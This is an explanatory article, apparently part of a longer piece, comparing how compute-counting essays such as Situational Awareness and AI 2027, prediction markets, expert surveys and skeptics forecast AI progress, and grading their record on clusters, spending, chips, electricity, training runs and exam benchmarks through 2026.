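# How compute-counting forecasts, prediction markets, expert surveys and skeptics predicted AI progress from 2023 to 2026

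## The forecasters, their methods and how their forecasts can be compared

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions, tied to dates, about what AI systems will be able to do, how much computing power and money will go into them, and how soon they will match people at work. Such forecasts multiplied after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. By the end of 2026, the dates in many of them had passed.

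People made these forecasts in four main ways. Some writers counted the computing power developers were using, estimated how much more they would soon use, and inferred future AI abilities from the total. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets pooled the judgments of many people. Research groups surveyed machine learning researchers and other experts. Skeptics based their forecasts on weaknesses in the technology that they expected to last.

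### Counting orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a tenfold increase, so two OOMs are a factor of 100 and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. The best-known forecast that uses OOMs is *Situational Awareness*, in which Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, added up the OOMs he expected between GPT-4 and the end of 2027.

What he counts is effective compute, meaning the computing power that goes into training a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power, it adds one OOM. Because OOMs are logarithms, the two parts add:

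OOMs of effective compute = OOMs of computing power + OOMs of algorithmic efficiency

For computing power, Aschenbrenner used figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year over a decade and a half, where one OOM is a tenfold increase. For algorithms, the best data come from image recognition, where efficiency also improved by about 0.5 OOMs a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar but less certain rate for language models. Together, the two trends add up to about one OOM a year, or a 10,000-fold gain over four years.

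Aschenbrenner reached his headline figure of 100,000 times by estimating the total gains by the end of 2027, rather than just extending the yearly rates. He thought 2 OOMs of extra computing power "very likely" by then, from a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars, and 3 OOMs plausible, from one costing $100 billion or more. For algorithms he expected between 1 and 3 OOMs, with 2 as his best guess. Together these give a range of 3 to 6 OOMs, and his best guess of about 5 uses the higher figure for computing power. Some of the difference from the yearly rates also arises because the end of 2027 is almost five years after GPT-4's release. He wrote that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company in 2027 could train its equal in a minute. Anyone who grades the essay has to choose between the yearly rates and the headline figure, which can differ by a factor of ten.

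Aschenbrenner left one more source of progress out of the sum. He used "unhobbling" to mean gains made after the main training, such as step-by-step reasoning, tools, and software that turns a chatbot into an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps. He estimated that step-by-step reasoning gave more than a tenfold gain in effective compute on mathematics problems. On a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, GPT-4's score rose from 5% to nearly 40% as its later training, tools and agent software improved, though the underlying model stayed the same. He thought unhobbling might matter about as much as computing power or algorithms, but conceded that it is hard to measure on the same scale.

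He used past progress to estimate what abilities that total would bring. Effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, a jump he likened to going from a preschooler to a smart high schooler. He expected about 5 more OOMs to bring a second jump of that size, to models that outperform people with doctorates, and he expected unhobbling to make them work like remote colleagues. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" for models to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, which is roughly what he meant by artificial general intelligence (AGI).

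This last step is much weaker than the arithmetic. Aschenbrenner had evidence that performance rises smoothly with scale, since OpenAI had shown a consistent trend on coding problems over 6 OOMs of compute. But no one can tell from a smooth trend in test scores which score would mean that a model can do a job. The school comparison rests on a single earlier jump and relies heavily on exams. By his own account, GPT-4 could think coherently only for the equivalent of a few minutes, a limit that high schoolers don't have. The low end of his range, 3 OOMs, is also smaller than the earlier jump he expected it to repeat. He warned of large error bars and said that developers might run out of internet text to train on, or that unhobbling might stop at "merely expert chatbots", but he didn't quantify either risk.

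In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, using comparisons with the human brain, a human lifetime of learning and the whole of evolution. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computing power. Her method produces a probability for each year instead of a storyline, but it relies on biological comparisons that nobody can test. In 2022 she moved her own dates earlier.

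*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shares the first half of Aschenbrenner's method. It describes, in dated episodes, AI taking over AI research during 2027. Its compute estimates come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading company's share of it by a factor of 1.5. The leading company's compute would therefore grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, or 0.53 OOM, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's rate. AI 2027's *Research* page gives 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute by 2027, the same 3 OOMs that Aschenbrenner called plausible.

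The AI Futures Project did not infer abilities from that total. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, far faster and more cheaply. One of their two models extends a trend in time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a set success rate. In March 2025 the horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes, and their central estimate of its doubling time was 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months of work, or some 250 hours. That is 1,000 times 15 minutes, so reaching it would take ten doublings, or 45 months. At a constant doubling time, the superhuman coder would therefore arrive at the end of 2028. The model's median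 is earlier, in 2027, mainly because it allows for shorter doubling times and for AI speeding up its own development.

Their other model, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on a set of AI research tasks. It then adds months for each remaining difference between those tasks and a real job, such as huge codebases or the lack of automatic feedback. With factors outside both models included, the median was 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for three professional forecasters. The 80% intervals for all three estimates ran to 2040 or beyond. The scenario uses one of the most likely single years, which is earlier than all three medians. The group starts from a trend, and AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start".

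### Platforms, markets, surveys and skeptics

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast events, dates and quantities without betting money. They give probabilities for events and ranges for dates and quantities, and can revise them until the question closes. The site combines these forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. At the time of its 2023 review, the site also published a "Metaculus prediction", which gave more weight to people with better records and moved the result further from 50% to offset the crowd's caution.

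In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, the market implies a 60% chance. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, so traders can profit by correcting a wrong price. Manifold uses play money, which gives traders weaker incentives, but any user can write a question there, so it covers many more AI topics, with looser rules. One play-money market, *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, stood at 60%. Its creator had reserved the right to settle it at their own degree of belief if no test results appeared in time, so the price was partly a forecast of one person's opinion.

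The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It brought together experts and superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, and exchanged written arguments to try to persuade each other. The organisers asked about catastrophes later in the century and about AI benchmarks a few years ahead. On the benchmarks, both groups mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

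Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which surveys people who have published at leading machine learning venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Each respondent saw four of 39 tasks and gave three years, with a probability for each year, per task. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do the task. The rest gave the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves.

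That mean can conceal disagreement. If half of the respondents give a task a 90% chance within ten years and the other half give it 10%, the mean is 50%, a figure nobody gave. Answers also varied with the form of the question. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally because they did not know which was more accurate. They counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could build it in less than a year if it chose to, which makes forecasts harder to grade because a task can meet that test before anyone has shown it in public.

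The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also from the Forecasting Research Institute, began in June 2025 and should continue through 2028. It surveys more than 300 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people answer in repeated waves, researchers can track how opinions change and later check whose were right. An early question asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick a scenario of rapid AI progress as the best match. The experts' answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance they gave the scenario. The two are different, because an expert could be sure that 23% of colleagues would pick the scenario and still think it very unlikely. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out.

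The AI Digest survey collects forecasts for only a year ahead. Anyone can enter, and the first round, around the end of 2024, covered 2025. A January 2026 post on the AI Futures Project blog invited readers to the second round, which had questions on benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up people's work. The short lead times mean the forecasts can be checked quickly, but they provide little information about the dates that compute counters care about most.

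Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the best-known skeptic of the period. He regards invented facts and unreliable reasoning as faults of the approach itself and predicts that larger models will not fix them. He states his predictions mostly in words rather than numbers and grades them himself. Aschenbrenner criticized him because GPT-3 overcame limits he had claimed for GPT-2, and GPT-4 overcame limits he had claimed for GPT-3, but Aschenbrenner is an opponent and chose those examples. Other skeptics have made predictions on terms that anyone can check. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029, and GPT-4 got an A two months later.

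| Forecaster | When | About what | Probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | 2016, 2022, 2023 | Dozens of tasks, several occupations, HLMI | Yes, three pairs per person |
| Cotra | 2020, revised 2022 | Year in which transformative AI becomes affordable to train | Yes |
| Metaculus | Continuous | Benchmarks, AI dates, chips, policy, companies | Yes |
| Prediction markets | Continuous | Mostly events with near dates | Yes, through prices |
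| XPT | June to October 2022 | AI benchmarks, long-run risks | Yes |
| Marcus | Repeatedly | Reliability, limits of scaling, the AI business | Mostly not |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Effective compute, agents and AGI by 2027; industry and politics | No, but ranges for some quantities |
| AI Digest survey | Yearly since about the end of 2024 | Benchmarks, revenue, public opinion one year ahead | Numerical estimates |
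| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Course of AI from 2025 through 2027 | Not in the story; yes in the supporting forecasts |
| LEAP | Repeatedly since June 2025 | Science, work, energy and society, often for 2030 and 2040 | Yes, with some questions about the panel's own future views |

### Brier scores and pace multipliers

The Brier score is the usual measure for yes-or-no questions with stated probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two events that do not, has squared errors of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, for a score of about 0.16. Someone who answers 50% every time scores exactly 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

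A good forecaster can still get a poor (high) Brier score on hard questions. If a person's 30% forecasts come true exactly 30% of the time, their expected score on those questions is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, even though those forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Brier scores therefore rank forecasters reliably only when everyone answered the same questions. Metaculus also uses a "peer score", which adjusts for difficulty by comparing each person with everyone else on the same question.

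Scenarios usually describe a path without giving probabilities, so a pace multiplier, which compares actual progress with the predicted pace, is more useful for judging them. Suppose someone predicts in January that a benchmark score will climb steadily from 20% to 60% over twelve months. A year later it is 40%, the score predicted for July. Six months of predicted progress took twelve months, so the multiplier is 0.5, where 1 would mean on schedule. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses this kind of measure and puts quantitative progress during 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

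The choice of scale can change a forecast's score. Suppose a company's revenue was forecast to grow from $1 billion to $8 billion in a year and reached $4 billion. It completed two of the three predicted doublings, which gives a score of 0.67, but it gained $3 billion of the predicted $7 billion, which gives 0.43. Doublings are the natural scale for anything that grows exponentially, but a grader should state which scale they used.

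A wrong starting value distorts the comparison more. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* before METR published a study suggesting that AI tools slowed programmers down. The group later decided that its figure for uplift in early 2025 had been too high. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as that original figure, so uplift appears not to have risen over the year if the original figure is used as the starting point, even though the group believes it rose a good deal.

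### The record at the start of 2023

Two of these sources had a record on AI long enough to score when the period began. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 ESPAI's forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, which ranged from folding laundry to writing Python code. About six and a half years had passed since the survey, but he checked the forecasts for only the first five and a half. To respect the definition of "feasible", he allowed a year for a lab to build a system that could do the task. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The researchers' median answers implied about 9.

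Their Brier score was 0.21. Levermore then moved every date to test whether predicting faster or slower progress would have scored better. Moving each milestone 1.5 times further away raised the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures), and moving each one 1.5 times nearer raised it to 0.29. Even shifts of 1.2 times made it worse, at 0.25 and 0.24. This suggests that the researchers, as a group, had the overall speed of progress about right.

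The researchers showed much less skill in telling which milestones would come first. They expected 28% of the milestones to be met, and the actual share was 31% (10 of 32). Someone who gave every milestone a 28% chance would have scored about 0.22. Levermore used a comparison more favorable to the researchers, shuffling their forecasts at random among the milestones, which gave a score of 0.31. But shuffling produces confident errors that giving every milestone the same probability avoids. His method also made the researchers' own score slightly worse, because he rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability they had given and could count only what labs had made public.

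Checking forecasts early favors those that predicted distant dates. A researcher who put a task 50 years away gets full credit in year six if it hasn't happened yet, even if it happens in year ten. Levermore himself doubted that accuracy on the near milestones is strong evidence of accuracy on the distant ones.

The evidence on Metaculus was more contested. Critics had described its AI forecasts as near chance, citing a Brier score of 0.237 for the community prediction, compared with 0.126 across all subjects on the site. Metaculus staff replied that the 0.237 came from a small subset of questions. Over all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions on AI, the community scored 0.207 and the weighted Metaculus prediction 0.182. The staff also ran a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, so that events given a 30% chance happened 30% of the time. The community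 still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, the community scored 0.096 on a related measure, compared with 0.172 for a forecast made with no knowledge of the subject.

The staff were defending their own product, but they were right that 0.207 is better than a coin flip. That score is an average over each question's whole life, including the last weeks, when the answer is often clear. Six months before AI questions settled, the community prediction averaged 0.240 on 21 questions, and a year before it averaged 0.254 on 13, which is chance level. The weighted prediction did far better, averaging 0.119 at six months and 0.107 at a year. On this small sample, the crowd's forecasts contained useful information about AI half a year ahead, but the plain median did not capture it.

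The early Metaculus crowd leaned towards expecting too much AI progress. On 41 questions about whether some development would occur by a given date, its forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would occur, and 11 did. But the best-known miss of those years was an underestimate. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted the best score for June 2022 on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and the actual score was above the top of their range, as Aschenbrenner points out. At the start of 2023, this record therefore didn't show whether to adjust AI forecasts up or down.

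### Why the forecasts are hard to compare

Lead time, the gap between making a forecast and being able to check it, differs widely among these sources. Entrants in the AI Digest survey forecast one year ahead with the latest models at hand. XPT participants predicted 2025 from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Even a one-year difference can matter a great deal. Grace and colleagues found that the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI. A forecaster from 2024 may therefore beat one from 2022 because of two more years of news rather than a better method. Metaculus and the markets allow a fairer test, because anyone can look up what they showed on the day another forecast came out.

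Forecasts made in words raise a different problem because they can't be given a Brier score. Calling AGI in 2027 "strikingly plausible", for example, is compatible with either outcome. Graders give verdicts instead. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. This kind of count gives bold and safe predictions the same weight, and it depends on how the grader divides the essay into predictions. Calibration compares stated probabilities with how often things happen, and Aschenbrenner stated none, so his OOM framework can't strictly be "unusually well calibrated", as Dubach (2026) calls it in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Dubach can show that many of the technical predictions came true or were heading that way, but not how sure Aschenbrenner should have been.

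*AI 2027* has the opposite difficulty, because it offers two dates to grade. A superhuman coder in 2029 would be two years later than in the story but a year earlier than Lifland's all-things-considered median of 2030.

People who already hold a view usually choose the questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the AI Digest survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in abilities and then to danger. Someone with that view will ask about coding, hacking and AI research, while a skeptic will ask whether chatbots still make things up, so both can be right about their own questions in the same year.

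The mix of questions in a survey can change how accurate its forecasts appear, even when nobody intends it. In the 2016 ESPAI, 11 of the 32 tasks concerned games or robots. By Levermore's assessment, progress in those fields was slower than the researchers expected, while progress in writing and coding was faster. These errors partly cancelled out, so the researchers' forecasts of the speed of progress looked about right. If the survey had included more questions about text and fewer about Atari, the same researchers would have appeared to expect progress too late.

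## Training compute, chips and investment

Compute-counting forecasts should be most accurate about hardware and spending, since those are what they count. Aschenbrenner forecast both in the *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His baseline was the cluster that trained GPT-4, about 25,000 older Nvidia chips, which he treated as equal to 10,000 H100s, the standard AI chip of 2024. He assumed that the largest cluster would grow by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, and that it would need one kilowatt per chip. He guessed that the world's total AI spending would grow more slowly, roughly doubling each year.

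Ten months later, in a forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean estimated how many chips factories could make, given limited capacity for producing memory and for advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory. Both forecasters counted chips in H100-equivalents, which express the processing power of any chip as a number of H100s.

| Quantity | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Aschenbrenner, 2026 | Dean, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
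| Largest training cluster | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 100 MW | 1 million, 1 GW | – |
| AI investment in the year | $150 billion | $500 billion | $600 billion |
| AI chips made in the year, in H100-equivalents | 5–10 million | Tens of millions | 25 million |
| AI's electricity use worldwide | 1–2% of US production | 5% of US production, about 24 GW | 29 GW |

### Clusters, spending and chips

Aschenbrenner's trend line put the largest cluster at about 300,000 H100s in mid-2025. Public evidence at the time showed clusters of only 100,000 to 150,000, at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and at Meta, a third to a half of an order of magnitude below the trend line. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors that the company was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, but it seems to have used only 32,000.

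Better data later removed most of this gap, at least for data centers. Epoch AI now puts Colossus at 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. It puts Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, at 300,000 on June 23, 2025, right on the line. Since August 2024, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, or 0.52 OOM a year. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, to pass a million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and its *AI data centers* page described it as the world's largest in November.

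New Carlisle was the largest AI data center by power capacity in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Aschenbrenner had forecast 1 GW for the largest site. Epoch AI estimates power from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Aschenbrenner's forecast was close even if the estimate is off by that much.

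His figures for 2028 look too high. He expected a cluster of 10 million H100s drawing 10 GW, but the largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW that year. A company could still reach his total by training one model across several sites, a possibility he raised.

AI spending grew faster than Aschenbrenner predicted. His path implied roughly $270 billion worldwide in 2025, but Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to invest about $320 billion that year, although not all of it was for AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that AI capital spending would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year. That is almost double Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026 and two-thirds more than Dean's. Both had expected spending to first reach $1 trillion a year in 2027.

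Chip output ran slightly ahead of Dean's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, that the world's stock tripled during that year, and that the year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. These figures imply about 5 million new H100-equivalents in 2024, at the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range, and 13 million in 2025. Dean had forecast 5 million and 11 million. According to a November 2026 headline among Epoch AI's *Publications*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. Dean had expected 2.2-fold growth during 2026.

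Aschenbrenner forecast that in 2026 AI would take about 25% of the advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI processors, up from 5–10% in 2024. That implies a share in the low to mid-teens for 2025, and whether this looks right depends on the estimate of TSMC's total advanced output. The bank Morgan Stanley projected that AI processors would use 688,000 silicon wafers in 2025. That is only 6% or 7% of the output TSMC's own reports suggest for its newer production lines, but 14% on the basis Aschenbrenner used, his own estimate that TSMC's capacity in 2024 was 400,000 wafers a month. His warning that packaging and memory would be the near-term bottlenecks held up better. The memory maker SK Hynix had sold almost all of its 2025 output in advance.

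### Electricity

Aschenbrenner's projection implies that AI would use about 3% of US electricity production in 2025. Existing AI use plus the power that technology companies had contracted for by June 2025 totaled 11 to 14 GW, or 2.3% to 2.9% of production. This total is close to the projection, but it includes power that no AI data center was using yet, such as the output of a Three Mile Island reactor that Microsoft is paying to restart.

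OpenAI's own figures allow a better check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records that the company disclosed capacity of 0.2 GW for the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW for the end of 2024. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW for the end of 2025, when Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. If everyone else got as much computing from each watt, AI's total capacity was 13 to 19 GW, or 2.6% to 3.9% of US electricity production. This agrees with Aschenbrenner's path and with Dean's 15 GW for 2025. The true figure may be higher, because older chips need more power for the same work.

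Dubach cites a much lower growth rate of 22% in 2025, which is S&P Global's estimate for data centers' grid power. The estimate covers ordinary computing as well as AI, and it leaves out electricity that companies generate on site. On-site generation matters more as companies turn to gas, which Aschenbrenner had recommended as the quickest source of power. Meta, for example, has ordered ten gas plants for its planned Hyperion site.

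### The largest training run

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A trend line that starts at that figure in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and rises by half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year provides a baseline for comparing later models.

In June 2025, xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an OOM above the line. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were roughly a quarter to a half of an OOM below it, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training, was three-quarters of an OOM below. There was no usable estimate for OpenAI's reasoning models or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best models of the time. The other estimates were uncertain. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was counted as below the line, but Dean's figure of about 3 × 10²⁶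 FLOP for OpenAI's big 2024 training run would put it above.

The largest training runs then stopped growing, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't yet know how to use much more compute well in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from raw text, and that competition gave it no time to find out. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5's, but stressed that this was very uncertain. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known.

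Aschenbrenner's trend line reaches 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in June 2026 and 1.6 × 10²⁷ at the end of the year. If Grok 4 still holds the record, the line is half an order of magnitude too high. An informal estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 would put it slightly above the line, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed that figure. Epoch AI has little data on any closed model after early 2025, so no one outside the companies can say with confidence that a training run has clearly exceeded GPT-4.5's compute.

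*AI 2027* was further off. Dean's schedule has training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ by March 2027. After GPT-5 came out, *Checking in on AI-2027* called the first of these "increasingly plausible" because OpenAI seemed to have a stronger model in development. That assessment was generous, since the largest known run a year later was still only half that size. The last run on the schedule would be 40 times the size of Grok 4's.

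The hardware for bigger runs existed. Dean assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run uses 40% of that capacity. At that rate, 300,000 H100s would complete 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, and a million would complete about 3.5 × 10²⁷. But companies also used their chips for experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI says GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

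Dean's forecast of the leading company's total compute was much more accurate. His figures imply about 1.6 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million. He expected the leader to spend $30 billion to $40 billion on compute in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion, and by the third quarter Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. The AI Futures Project similarly found that the scenario's compute predictions for 2025 were mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run.

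### Algorithms and unhobbling

Half of the order of magnitude (OOM) that Aschenbrenner forecasts each year comes from better algorithms, which companies keep secret. Outsiders can check his rate only by multiplying together the savings that researchers have published. New optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each piece of text, might save a factor of 2 to 3, and better training data 1.2 to 1.8. Together, these might cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.6 to 10.8.

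The yearly rate depends on the time span used. Over the 27 months from GPT-4's release to June 2025, the gains come to between 0.25 and 0.46 OOM a year, a little under Aschenbrenner's rate. Over 15 months, they come to between 0.44 and 0.83. Almost any rate from 0.2 to 0.8 is defensible, including his estimate and a rate half as large.

The factors are also doubtful. Researchers often announce optimizers with large compute savings, but few of these are used in big training runs. Google's Switch Transformer, a main piece of evidence for mixture-of-experts, dates from 2021, so GPT-4 may already have had that gain. The savings from different methods may also overlap. However, secret methods could make the real gains larger than the factors suggest, since a company that found a better algorithm would have good reason not to publish it.

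Unhobbling is even harder to measure. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, raised a model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0% by rewarding correct answers, with no extra training on raw text. Nobody knows how much more training on raw text would have produced the same improvement, so the gain can't be stated precisely in OOMs. The gain also varies with the test. OpenAI's computer-using agent, for example, scored 87% on one set of web tasks and 58% on another. Estimates of 0.2 to 0.9 OOM a year for all such gains are little more than guesses.

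### What others expected

Financial analysts and chip companies forecast some of the same quantities, and most expected slower growth than Aschenbrenner did. According to his Situational Awareness, Wall Street analysts in mid-2024 mostly expected Nvidia's revenue to grow by 10% to 20% in 2025, while he expected it to pass $200 billion, well over 50% more than their figure. Nvidia's AI sales have grown by about 70% a year since their 2023 jump, according to Epoch AI. The chip designer AMD had forecast a $400 billion market for AI processors by 2027, from which Aschenbrenner inferred more than $700 billion of total AI spending. Actual spending was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Aschenbrenner chose these comparisons to make his own numbers look reasonable, but the outcomes favored him.

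Evidence from forecasting crowds is less direct. The XPT's organisers have scored 38 of its questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The group's median was more accurate, but still not clearly better than the algorithm. Aschenbrenner also made most of his hardware forecasts by extending trends. The organisers caution that the algorithm did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly, unlike AI investment.

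Some crowd forecasting questions about inputs are still open. The XPT included a question about US spending on computer research in 2030. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs a public forecasting site, asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. It will settle the question using Epoch AI's database or other research groups' estimates, so a company that keeps its training compute secret could pass the threshold without anyone being able to confirm it.

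### From compute to abilities

The build-out was still under way in late 2026, although many of Aschenbrenner's critics had expected shortages of money, chips or power to stop it. That removes one objection to his forecast of AGI by 2027, but it does not test his claim about what abilities the extra compute would bring. GPT-4.5 is a reason for caution about that claim. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI then made a better model, GPT-5, with less training compute.

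When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, seven of the 15 quantitative predictions it scored were about compute. The group weighted each category of prediction equally and found that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Weighting each prediction equally would have raised that figure to about 75%. The group prefers the lower figure because most of its uncertainty is about what abilities a given amount of compute will produce.

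## Exam benchmarks and the mathematical olympiad

Exam scores give some of the clearest early evidence of what AI systems could do with more compute. Exams are easy to grade, and several groups forecast the scores years ahead with full probability distributions. Most of these groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but the size of the error varied widely with the forecaster and the date of the forecast.

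### The contest on MATH and MMLU

The August 2021 forecasts for MATH, the set of high-school competition problems, came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, ran on the forecasting site Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score any AI system would reach on MATH and three other tests by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. One of the three, MMLU, is a set of multiple-choice exams that range from high school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and the ability to classify images altered to fool the model.

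| Test | Median forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both exam scores fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, they expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so AI almost reached the 2025 score three years early. Measured from August 2021, AI progressed a little over 4 times as fast as forecast.

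In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner used this miss to argue that even professionals keep underestimating deep learning, and that trend lines deserve more trust than intuitions about what AI can't do. But he picked the most dramatic of the four results, and progress on altered images was slower than forecast. Google also published its 50.3% result on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts settled. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed one day earlier, the same forecasters would have been too optimistic. The timing explains only the first year's miss, though. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%, more than three times what they had predicted for that date.

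The forecasters also had weak incentives, with an average prize of about $20 per person for each yearly question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But better conditions didn't help much. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety could enter any distribution, but AI's 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

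People who worked on AI made no better forecasts. Steinhardt had found the forecast of 52% by 2025 surprisingly high. Alexander Wei, one of his doctoral students, predicted 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic, as he recalls in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). That month, Wei was leading the OpenAI team whose model reached a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a much harder test.

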